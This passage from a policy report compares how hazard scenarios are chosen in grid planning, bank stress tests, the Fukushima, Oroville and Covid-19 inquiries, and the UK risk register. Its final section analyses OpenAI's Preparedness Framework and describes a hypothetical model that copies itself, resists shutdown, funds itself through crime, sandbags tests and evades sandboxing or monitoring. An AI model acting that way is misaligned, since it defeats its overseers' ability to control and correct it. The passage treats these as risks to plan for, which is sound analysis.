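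Most entries in TPL-001 begin with an equipment failure, whereas TPL-008-1 begins with the weather, which can raise demand and disable many power stations at the same time. At least once every five years, planners in each zone must jointly study how the grid would cope with benchmark episodes of extreme heat and extreme cold. If the simulated grid fails in certain ways, they must write corrective action plans. A plan may include cutting off customers, but only if the planners consider and document alternatives. They must also show their plans to retail electricity regulators, who can comment.

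Extreme weather therefore carries a firmer duty than the extreme events in TPL-001. Compliance phases in over five years, which is also much quicker.

NERC chose the benchmarks from 43 years of weather records, and planners can propose their own for NERC's approval. Even in a stable climate, an episode with a 1 percent chance of occurring each year would have only a 35 percent chance of appearing in a record that short. FERC agreed with NERC that projections of future weather could improve the benchmarks, and said it expected NERC to keep adding to its library of events. Planners can study each new benchmark without waiting for a new standard.

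### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power, in some parts of Spain for 16 hours. An official panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

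The mechanism involves reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and some equipment without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, while equipment producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to balance it locally. Spain's large solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when they generated less, they also absorbed less and the voltage rose.

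The collapse went like this:

1. Shortly after noon, power flows began to oscillate, in two separate episodes. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. But lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, so these measures also raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this removed about 100 megavars of absorption (a megavar is the unit of reactive power).
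3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because its voltage was too high. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and another 165 megavars of absorption.
4. About 19 seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and then 928 megawatts more across several provinces. Every loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained.
5. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Five seconds later the last link to France had gone.

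Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that operators' calculations that morning had found the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it could lose any one line, transformer or generator and keep running. This was probably correct for the failures the check covers. But Albustami and Taha point out that the usual real-time version of the check covers voltages on the transmission network and ignores the settings at which relays inside individual plants disconnect those plants. It therefore cannot detect a chain of plants tripping on high voltage.

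The emergency defences were also designed for a different kind of failure. Both countries had automatic schemes that cut off customers when generation runs short and the grid's frequency falls. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found these schemes worked exactly as designed but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. They may even have made things worse, because cutting off customers can raise the voltage further. The panel recommended that defence plans deal explicitly with fast changes in voltage.

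Engineers had some excuse. The panel noted that nobody had previously linked cascading voltage rises to a blackout anywhere in Europe, as Modern Power Systems reported after the panel's first findings. Bialek adds that researchers had studied low voltage much more than high voltage, because low voltage seemed the main danger. This is good evidence that planners had not prepared for the sequence, but much weaker evidence that they could not have prepared for it.

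The weaknesses were visible, and most could be identified without imagining a new kind of blackout. Spanish rules allowed the main 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while the usual European ceiling is 420. Some plants were required to stay connected only up to 435, so there was no margin between the highest permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Some owners had set their protection even lower than the rules allowed. Several large conventional power stations provided less voltage support than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. Spain had plenty of shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but about 42 percent of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and operators had to switch them by hand.

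EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, also describes earlier warnings: Spain had persistent trouble with high voltage, including repeated breaches of the limits and frequent disconnections of plants and customers. On the day of the blackout, fewer units were scheduled to control voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025, partly because one had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it. The review was paid for by two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in findings that point to the grid operator. But the panel's conclusions about thin margins and slow manual switching support much of the review's account.

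Albustami and Taha conclude that the minute-by-minute path would have been hard to predict, but the mechanism was visible and neglected. They built a screening method to show that operators could look for it. On a simulated 2,000-node grid in a state similar to Spain's, the method flagged the initial drop in renewable output as dangerous before it happened. It also flagged 45 of the 73 other events in its library, including all 33 that a full simulation found dangerous. The other 12 were false alarms, which are tolerable if engineers can check each one by simulation.

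This success partly reflects hindsight, since the method was developed after the blackout and looks for the mechanism that caused it. It also needs data that operators often lack. In tests on four smaller model grids, the method was inconclusive for 98 percent of the plants when it used measurements only from the transmission side. A better list of contingencies would therefore not have been enough in Spain without better information about what was happening inside the plants.

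A more general defence, like the full-sized spillway at Edenville, would not have required planners to list the exact sequence of events in advance. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Great Britain and Portugal already used wind and solar plants to control voltage. If Spain's plants had done the same, they would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, whatever the cause.

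It is not yet clear how much of this will become compulsory. The panel recommended automatic switching of reactors, voltage control by renewable plants and a stricter voltage limit in Spain, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) notes that the necessary technology already exists. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. Two of them extend advice from an investigation into a 2024 incident in south-east Europe to cover fast cascades from high voltage. The panel thought that incident and the 2025 blackout had remarkably similar causes.

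### A stress test that stood still

Bank supervisors use a much shorter list of scenarios than grid planners do, often a single imagined recession. A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in that recession and whether its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would be large enough. Later events can show whether the scenario and the model used to estimate losses were any good.

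The worst result so far involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to help set how much capital they had to hold. A 1992 law outlined the test. It required the companies to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses combined with a large move in interest rates, plus 30 percent more for management failures and other operating risks. OFHEO based the mortgage losses on a real regional disaster, the losses on loans from 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma.

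The test was demanding on paper, and both companies were still passing it in 2008. That September the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided about $187 billion to keep them solvent.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the part of OFHEO's stress test that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform. They found that OFHEO left the model and its parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force. They also found that the house-price scenario was not severe enough. It was based on a slump in one region, but prices across the country fell by roughly a quarter after 2006.

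Either fault would have made the required capital too small, and together they multiply. Suppose a company guarantees $1,000 billion of mortgages and loses 30 percent of the value of each one that defaults. An old model predicts that 3 percent will default in the official scenario, for a loss of $9 billion. If borrowers have become riskier since then, an updated model might predict 6 percent and a loss of $18 billion. If prices then fall much further than in the scenario, and defaults double again, the loss is $36 billion. The company has passed a test that covered a quarter of its losses. (These figures are invented, but they show how two moderate errors can produce a very large one.)

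Correcting one fault would not have corrected the other. OFHEO needed a scenario with a deeper slump, and it also needed to update its estimates of default as mortgages changed. Re-estimating the model every year was routine work, so neglecting it is harder to excuse than failing to foresee the largest fall in house prices since the 1930s. But OFHEO had written the model into a formal regulation, so any change required new rulemaking, which probably discouraged updates.

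### Silicon Valley Bank

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began testing large banks every year with new scenarios. New scenarios can still all resemble each other. For years, the most severe one was a deep recession in which interest rates fell or stayed very low. Rates usually do this in a recession, and a recession is a serious danger for banks whose borrowers lose their jobs, but the scenario does not test a bank whose main danger is a rise in rates.

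Silicon Valley Bank was such a bank. Its deposits from technology companies had grown rapidly, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid low interest. When the Federal Reserve raised rates rapidly in 2022, the market value of those bonds fell. By the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, and its total equity was about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank keep most of this loss out of its capital figures. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

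The Federal Reserve's scenario for 2022 kept short-term rates near zero. Its scenario for 2023, published a month before the failure, had rates falling sharply. Supervisors had tested for rising rates at least once before. In 2015, the Federal Reserve's additional "adverse" scenario included a rapid rise in both short- and long-term rates. After a 2018 law reduced the number of scenarios it had to run, the Federal Reserve dropped the adverse one.

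A better scenario alone would not have saved the bank. Under the rules at the time, its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, the bank breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off from 2017. In 2022 its managers responded partly by changing the assumptions in their model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank if rates rose. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but did not force it to correct them in time.

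Continuing review had therefore found the hazard, but nobody with the power to act on it did so. A listed scenario with a capital requirement would have made the problem harder to explain away, if the test had applied to the bank and counted losses on bonds it planned to keep. It would still have given little indication of the run's speed, because capital tests do not usually measure how many depositors might leave in a day.

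The Federal Reserve has since looked at a wider range of dangers. In 2024 it ran an "exploratory analysis" alongside the main test, with two scenarios in which banks suddenly had to pay more for their deposits. One of them combined this with rising rates and inflation. The results did not affect any bank's capital requirement, so the supervisor learned what such events would do without requiring banks to pay for a defence against them. This is close to how TPL-001 treats extreme events.

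### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works back to find what could have caused the failure, so it does not have to guess the right scenario at the start. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010, and American supervisors encourage it.

Imagine a bank with $10 billion of equity and $70 billion of long-term bonds, which lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. One point costs it $4.2 billion. The rise that would wipe out its equity is:

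10 / (70 × 0.06) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about that much during 2022. A conventional test in which rates fell by one percentage point would have shown the same bank gaining $4.2 billion on its bonds.

The analyst then asks whether anything could make the bank fail after a smaller rise. If large depositors would leave once half the equity had gone, a rise of 1.2 points would be enough. The bank then has to judge whether such a rise is plausible, and reduce the risk if it is. FERC's failure mode analysis also assesses likelihood last.

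Reverse tests depend on the good faith of the people who run them. A bank can nearly always find some absurd catastrophe that would destroy it, report that one, and conclude that it is safe. Supervisors can reduce this problem by asking for the mildest set of events that would cause failure. Someone also has to notice that depositors might all withdraw their money at once, because the calculation won't reveal that possibility. Supervisors could also compare the answers across banks and add any common weakness to the following year's scenarios, which would take little extra work.

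### Publishing the test

American banks have long complained that the Federal Reserve's stress tests are opaque. The results affect how much capital each large bank must hold, but the banks could not see the full models behind them, and requirements could jump from one year to the next. Banking groups sued over this in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. That October it proposed publishing its models in detail and explaining how it designs scenarios. It also proposed seeking public comment on each year's scenarios before using them, and on major changes to the models.

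Outsiders could then find mistakes, including missing scenarios. The Federal Reserve's economists are as prone as anyone to overlook omissions, and an outside comment might have led them to restore rising interest rates to the 2022 test. Banks could also plan their capital more easily.

But a bank that knows the exact test can also shift its business towards risks that the test measures badly. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the October proposals, and had warned that such changes could make the tests weaker and slower to adapt. The OFHEO case partly supports this objection. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as "complex and fully disclosed", yet its faults went uncorrected through years of disclosure.

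One failure is not enough evidence to blame disclosure, and a secret model that nobody updated would have been just as wrong. The more specific danger is that public comment makes every revision slow and contentious, as it did when the grid's list was revised to cover protection failures. The Federal Reserve could publish its models and still remain free to add a scenario at short notice when conditions change. Averaging would make this slightly less effective, because a newly discovered weakness would count for only half as much in the first year.

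## Inquiries into Fukushima, Covid-19 and the Oroville Dam

A supervisor who is free to add a scenario at short notice still has to notice that one is missing. Sometimes nobody could have imagined a disaster, as people often say afterwards. In other cases, planners may have considered the event and left it out, prepared for a much smaller version, or listed it at about the right size but relied on a defence that then failed.

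The remedy depends on which of these happened. If nobody had thought of the event, a more imaginative search helps. If experts had thought of it and nothing changed, the weak point is somewhere between the warning and the decision. If a defence failed, it needs better testing and maintenance, and a longer list of scenarios would not help.

At Fukushima, at Oroville and in Britain before Covid-19, someone had considered an event close to the one that happened, but then ruled it out or prepared for a smaller one. Defences also failed, but mostly because their designers had planned for a different event.

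### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the wave that reached the coast there in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. It put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres. In 2002 TEPCO applied a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and raised the design height to 5.7 metres, higher than the pumps. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), the regulator neither reviewed this figure nor updated the plant's licensing documents.

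The tsunami of 11 March 2011 was about 13.1 metres high just before it reached land, and the water rose to 14 or 15 metres above sea level in much of the plant. The earthquake had already cut every line from the grid. The water then destroyed the pumps that carried heat to the sea, disabled 11 of the 12 emergency diesel generators and flooded the batteries of two reactors. Fuel melted in three reactors over the next three days.

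TEPCO had listed a tsunami as a hazard, but at less than half the height of the one that arrived, and it had reasons to think that figure was too low. Over the previous decade or so, Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment from massive tsunamis, which seemed to have flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. In 2008 TEPCO simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake. The preliminary results reportedly suggested that a 9-metre tsunami could run up to a height of more than 15 metres at the plant. The company doubted the simulations and said it meant to follow them up with civil engineers, but apparently it never did. It told the regulator about the simulations on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

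An event expected once in 1,000 years has about a 4 percent chance of occurring during a plant's first 40 years. International guidance asked operators to protect plants against natural events as rare as once in 10,000 years.

TEPCO had some reason to distrust a single preliminary simulation, because even the best forecasters could be far wrong. Government seismologists had put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off this coast within 30 years at 99 percent. The earthquake that came had a magnitude of 9.0 and released nearly 180 times as much energy. But TEPCO's doubts were a reason to check the simulation. It had three years to do so, and the check would have cost very little compared with a seawall.

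A fairly modest defence might have helped Fukushima a lot. At the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles to the south, the owner had recently built a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps, and was still sealing the gaps where pipes entered. The tsunami flooded the pit that still had gaps, and the plant lost one diesel generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the other two. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tokai-2 would almost certainly have lost all three without this work. The wave was smaller there, however, so the same wall might not have saved Fukushima.

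The Japanese rules also show how open-ended duties can fail. The basic guide to reactor safety covered tsunamis only through a general clause on natural phenomena other than earthquakes, without naming them or giving a wave height to design for. A 2006 guide mentioned tsunamis but did not specify which ones a plant had to withstand. Japan's continuing review did not correct this. In February 2011 the regulator allowed the oldest reactor to run for another ten years, after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment, including corrosion, and did not reconsider the risk of a tsunami, which was the main danger.

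### Oroville

TEPCO never finished its investigation of the tsunami. Reviewers completed three formal searches, in 2004, 2009 and 2014, for ways that California's Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States, could fail. They used potential failure mode analysis, the method in FERC's guidelines.

The main spillway at Oroville is a concrete chute down a hillside. On 7 February 2017, fast-moving water got under the concrete through cracks and joints and lifted a section of the slab. The rock underneath was badly weathered, and the water washed it away along with more of the chute. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage, then reopened them but limited the flow, partly because they feared flooding the power station. The lake rose and ran over the emergency spillway, a weir above an unprotected slope, for the first time in the dam's history. The slope eroded back towards the weir so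 quickly that officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that the 2004 and 2009 reviews of the Oroville Dam had identified no failure modes of concern at either spillway. The 2014 review team essentially described both of the failures that began in 2017, but then ruled them out.

One reason was that the team defined failure mainly as an uncontrolled release of the lake. It asked whether erosion under a broken chute could spread back to the gates and decided that it could not, which may well have been correct. But a broken chute also left the operators without a safe way to lower the lake, and that led to the evacuation.

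The other reason was a belief that the rock would not erode. Geologists had described deep, irregular weathering in 1962 and advised protecting the rock wherever erosion would be critical. The final geological report left out their detailed borehole logs and opened with a much more favourable description. Outside groups questioned the emergency spillway in the early to mid-2000s, and FERC asked the owner, the California Department of Water Resources, to investigate. After a very brief review, the department said in 2005 that the bedrock would not erode. It attached borehole logs that suggested otherwise, and as far as the Independent Forensic Team knows, FERC did not notice the contradiction. A 2009 study assumed 3 to 4 feet of loose material on the slope, although one of its tables showed weathered material down to 36.5 feet.

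The heavy flow from the drains under the chute was also a visible sign of trouble. Engineers called it "mystifying" in 1969, and inspectors kept reporting it for decades, with less and less concern, until they considered it normal. The 2014 team also saw repairs in good condition and may have thought they had lasted since 2009, but workers had repaired the chute again in 2013.

The inspectors already knew about the cracks and the drain flow, so more frequent inspections would probably not have helped. The Independent Forensic Team wanted a thorough review of the original design and construction by people who understood spillways. It found no record of such a review for the chute in almost 50 years, and none of the three teams had included a spillway specialist.

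The failure at Oroville therefore lay mostly in how the team ruled out possibilities. A hazard that one team rejects may get no attention in later reviews. The 2014 report gave sound rock as a reason for its decision, and someone only had to check that against the boreholes. FERC (2018) had its own panel examine these reviews and suggest improvements, and the comprehensive assessments it now requires are close to what the forensic team wanted.

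### How Britain writes a worst case

A national government has to compare floods with terrorist attacks and epidemics, and cannot study each of them as closely as engineers can study a dam. Britain does this through the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains how officials produced the 2019 assessment:

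1. They consulted government departments, scientists, the intelligence agencies and industry, and listed risks that could plausibly occur within two years and do significant harm.
2. The department responsible for each risk wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of it.
3. Analysts estimated the chance of that scenario in the coming year. For deliberate attacks, they weighed the attackers' intent and capability against the country's vulnerability.
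4. They scored the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven scales, such as human welfare and economic damage, and combined the scores.
5. Independent experts challenged the results, which then went into a grid of likelihood against impact.

Officials also kept a reserve list of risks that did not qualify but that they wanted to watch. The list allows continuing review with few resources, but it protects nobody until someone promotes a risk from it and a department starts to prepare.

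The grid can understate a risk because one scenario represents a whole family of events. Suppose the chosen version has a 1 in 500 chance each year, and five other versions, which need somewhat different preparations, each have a 1 in 200 chance. The grid shows a risk of 0.2 percent, but the chance that at least one of the six will happen is about 2.7 percent.

The impact scale had a similar problem. In the 2020 register, the indicative range for the top level started at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people could get the same score as one that killed 800,000.

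### Covid-19 and the influenza plan

The former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2019 assessment had two scenarios for human infectious disease, and Covid-19 fell between them:

| | Influenza pandemic (scenario) | Other emerging disease (scenario) | Covid-19 (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
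| **UK deaths** | 820,000 | 200 | More than 225,000 by June 2023 |
| **UK illness** | 32.8 million people, half the population | 2,000 people | About 22 million official cases |

The death toll was well below the influenza figure, even allowing for the lockdowns and vaccines that reduced it, so a larger number in the plan would not have helped. The problem was what each scenario assumed about stopping the disease. The influenza scenario assumed mass illness, so planning concentrated on coping with it. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak while it was small. Neither assumption gave anyone a reason to build a testing and tracing system that could expand to cover the country.

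The figure of 200 deaths came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. In 2013 the government's advisers on dangerous pathogens said another such event was likely, but that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The health department still based its scenario on SARS alone, which produced a low figure that did not reflect the advisers' uncertainty.

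Influenza deserved first place on the list, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is the largest predictable threat of this kind. But the history of pandemics gives little reason to plan for influenza alone. Only two respiratory pandemics killed more than 100,000 people in Britain between 1889 and 2019, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and the one that began in 1889, which may have been caused by a coronavirus.

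The official assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it and received only interim plans from two health agencies, one of them marked internal. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed, whereas the oil companies in Clarke's study had written their fantasy documents.

Britain did have a 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza, but officials virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. In that sense, a plan for a listed risk failed too. It might have worked better against influenza, though it barely addressed how to prevent any disease from spreading. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the prime minister in 2013 that the national risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention. He raised the problem with officials twice more the following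 year, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

Hallett rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. That was reasonable, since SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that new coronaviruses could kill many of the people they infected. But she accepted that nobody could expect the country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and that false alarms have downsides.

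Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave a more practical defence. She said her office lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting existing capabilities quickly. This is a fair objection to covering every variation, but a much weaker one to adding a single scenario that requires a capability the others do not. In 2019, a scenario with a fast-spreading virus that contact tracing could slow would have exposed the gap in testing, while a second version of the influenza scenario with more deaths would have added little.

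Hallett made ten recommendations. The one most relevant to listed scenarios would replace reliance on a single reasonable worst case with a wider range of scenarios for each risk. Others deal with what happens after someone notices a problem. Governments would run a pandemic exercise across the whole country at least every three years, publishing its findings within three months and an action plan within six. Outside "red teams" would challenge official advice, and an independent statutory body would advise on preparedness. Walport's advice had reached the prime minister and still changed little, which suggests that these measures are at least as important as the extra scenarios.

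### What Britain changed, and where AI went

The Royal Academy of Engineering finished its review of the method in 2021, well before the inquiry reported. Its 13 recommendations included using several scenarios for each risk and maintaining a permanent capacity to identify emerging risks. The Academy also questioned an assumption behind the 2019 method, that preparing for the worst case would equip the country for milder and more likely versions. Covid-19 caused far fewer deaths than were projected in the influenza scenario, but the preparations were still wrong for it.

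In the following assessment, officials adopted many of the recommendations and included more general pandemic scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment, so outsiders could see much more of what the government was planning for. Since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have reassessed risks more regularly instead of in one periodic exercise.

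The UK government still uses the reasonable worst case, despite the inquiry. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. But the register now includes some variations, with 87 standalone risks, eight linked scenarios, and separate treatment of flooding from the sea, rivers and surface water. The entry for a national power failure draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

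The pandemic entry is no longer based on influenza. It describes "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, and puts the chance at 5 to 25 percent. Officials now estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, instead of the one year used in the 2019 method. The pandemic estimate looks sensible, because three respiratory pandemics, including Covid-19, have each killed more than 100,000 people in Britain in about 135 years, which implies a chance of roughly 10 percent in any five-year period.

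The engineers also recommended assessing chronic risks separately. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks cause harm over many years, so it is hard to define a worst-case event for them. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including climate change and resistance to antibiotics. Officials reviewed the evidence, held workshops on how each risk might develop and mapped how the risks could affect one another, but they did not place the risks on the grid of likelihood and impact.

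AI is one of the 26 risks in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its entry focuses on the most advanced models and covers cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation, biased decisions, lost jobs and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons. It does not discuss people losing control of an AI system. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all the risks in the register under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

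The 2026 register, published that July, kept this arrangement and added seven risks (Defence Online, 2026). Four are about digital systems: a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, disruption of data infrastructure, and a general digital failure like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The other three are interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. None is an AI system acting outside human control. The guide discusses AI mainly as a way to make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

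Whenever departments update their assessment of an acute risk, they must show how chronic risks, including AI, could appear in it or make it worse. This is a good way to deal with a technology that affects nearly everything, because the people who understand power failures or epidemics have to think about AI too.

It works less well for a hazard that does not fit any existing entry, since no department has to write a scenario for it or prepare a response. A loss of control could happen suddenly, which would make it acute by the government's definition. Officials had too little evidence to write a plausible scenario for disease X, so they described what the disease would do to the country without specifying the pathogen. They could do the same for a loss of control if they lack evidence about how it would happen. The government does not publish some highly sensitive risks, so the classified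 assessment may go further. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers possible futures for AI but is explicitly not a statement of policy.

### From fifteen scenarios to general capabilities

The United States had moved away from scenarios earlier and further. After the attacks of September 2001, federal officials wrote fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were deliberate attacks, including a nuclear explosion in a city and the release of anthrax. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. Planners identified the tasks each scenario would require and used them to list the capabilities the country should have.

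By early 2005, planners had included a hurricane of realistic size in their scenarios. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, the country still lacked an adequate defence, and the government's response was notoriously poor. A scenario only a few months old could hardly have changed much, but New Orleans had known about its hurricane risk for decades.

In March 2011 a presidential directive put general capabilities at the centre of planning. The first National Preparedness Goal, published that September, named 31 of them, such as public warning, search and rescue, and emergency shelter. These are general-purpose defences, since people who lose their homes need shelter whether the cause is an earthquake or a bombing. Britain's 2026 guide, which also includes scenarios, similarly cites national stockpiles and expert response teams as defences against many kinds of emergency.

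But a planner arranging shelter needs to know how many people will need it and for how long, and those estimates can only come from some kind of scenario. The American system kept scenarios for this purpose. States and large cities that received certain federal grants had to choose the threats that worried them most, estimate their effects and set targets for each capability. In practice, the change moved much of the choice of scenarios from Washington to local planners, who know their own rivers and factories better but are probably less able to judge a danger that no community has experienced.

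General capabilities are also a poor substitute for specialised defences, since shelters do not stop a virus and a city cannot develop a vaccine at short notice. Planning by capabilities did not guarantee a good result in the United States, where more than a million people died of Covid-19. The death toll does not show that this approach was worse than the British one, because the two countries differed in too many other ways.

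### Failures, hindsight and disasters that did not happen

Hindsight bias is a problem for all three inquiries. The Covid-19 inquiry identified more than 18,000 relevant documents, and in a collection that large someone will have warned about almost anything. It is hard to judge how damning TEPCO's 2008 simulation is, because nobody has counted how many equally alarming studies turned out to be wrong. The Carnegie Endowment carefully concludes that better practice "might", rather than "would", have revealed the scale of the tsunami.

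Hindsight also affects whether an investigator concludes that anyone had thought of the event, because the answer depends on how precisely the investigator describes it. TEPCO had considered a tsunami, but nobody had predicted that a magnitude 9.0 earthquake would send a 13-metre wave at the plant.

A fairer test is whether planners knew enough to choose a different defence. TEPCO needed to know only that the water might rise above 10 metres, which its own simulation suggested. The 2014 team at Oroville had described the broken chute and the eroding slope. British scientists had recognised coronaviruses as a danger, though they could not have known how this one would spread. The conclusion that these events were imaginable is well supported for Fukushima and Oroville, and somewhat less so for Covid-19.

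Inquiries leave out successes, and that omission is harder to correct for. The Carnegie Endowment lists four other occasions between 1999 and 2011, in France, India, Japan and the United States, when a flood or an earthquake hit a nuclear plant unexpectedly hard. Operators shut down every running reactor safely. A plant's spare margin is usually enough to prevent a meltdown when a natural hazard has been underestimated, but someone who read only about Fukushima might conclude otherwise. The four cases are not a full count, so they cannot give a reliable failure rate.

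Disasters that preparation prevented are the hardest to count. SARS, MERS and Ebola all stopped short of becoming pandemics, and it is hard to tell how much of this was due to planning and how much to the diseases themselves. Hallett argues that preparedness costs far less than going without it. This is very likely true of cheap measures, such as a plan for expanding testing, but for expensive ones the comparison would also have to include money spent preparing for emergencies that never came.

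Investigators could learn more by giving near misses the same attention as disasters. The near miss at Tokai-2 is unusually good evidence because the same tsunami reached two pump pits there, and only the sealed one stayed dry.

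## What AI developers and lawmakers have listed

Britain's risk register has no scenario for an AI system acting outside human control. AI developers list this danger, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks, in safety frameworks that they write and revise themselves. Since 2025, laws in Europe, California and New York have added their own lists. The lists overlap a lot, but a risk that brings strict duties under one can bring almost none under another.

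### OpenAI's five tests

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lists three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework sets five tests that a risk must pass to become a Tracked Category. The table applies these tests to a model that copies itself onto other computers, resists shutdown and funds itself through crime.

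| Test | What OpenAI asks | A model that spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone identify a causal path to severe harm? | Partly. The first steps are easy to describe, but the path from there to mass harm is vague. |
| Measurable | Do tests exist that closely track the danger? | Partly. Researchers can test whether a model can rent a server, but that is only one step. |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars? | Possibly, if many copies ran for a long time. |
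| Net new | Was it impossible with the tools of 2021? | Yes. Computer worms already existed, but they could not earn money or make plans. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Is the harm immediate, or impossible to put right? | Probably. Nobody could be sure of finding every copy. |

OpenAI has not published its verdict on each test, so the right-hand column is a reconstruction. It is consistent with OpenAI's overall decision to leave self-replication off the tracked list because the threat models, the accounts of how the harm would come about, were not mature enough.

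This risk scores highest on the tests for novelty and irreversibility, which are good reasons to prepare early, and lowest on the two tests that depend on how well people understand it. The measurability test is sensible, since a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger anything. But it can also exclude a danger because researchers know little about it, which is usually true of new hazards.

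OpenAI puts such risks in five "Research Categories": self-replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The company promises to develop threat models for these risks, work on measuring them, and publish summaries where it can. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the framework, including moving a risk to the tracked list. British officials are required to do less about the risks on their reserve list. Some research categories also affect how OpenAI handles tracked risks. For example, if a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI could assume a conservative upper limit for its abilities.

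OpenAI's duties become much heavier once it tracks a risk. Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft during development and have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Before using the model widely inside the company, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. According to the entry, this is because a model that could get past sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) or monitoring might undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

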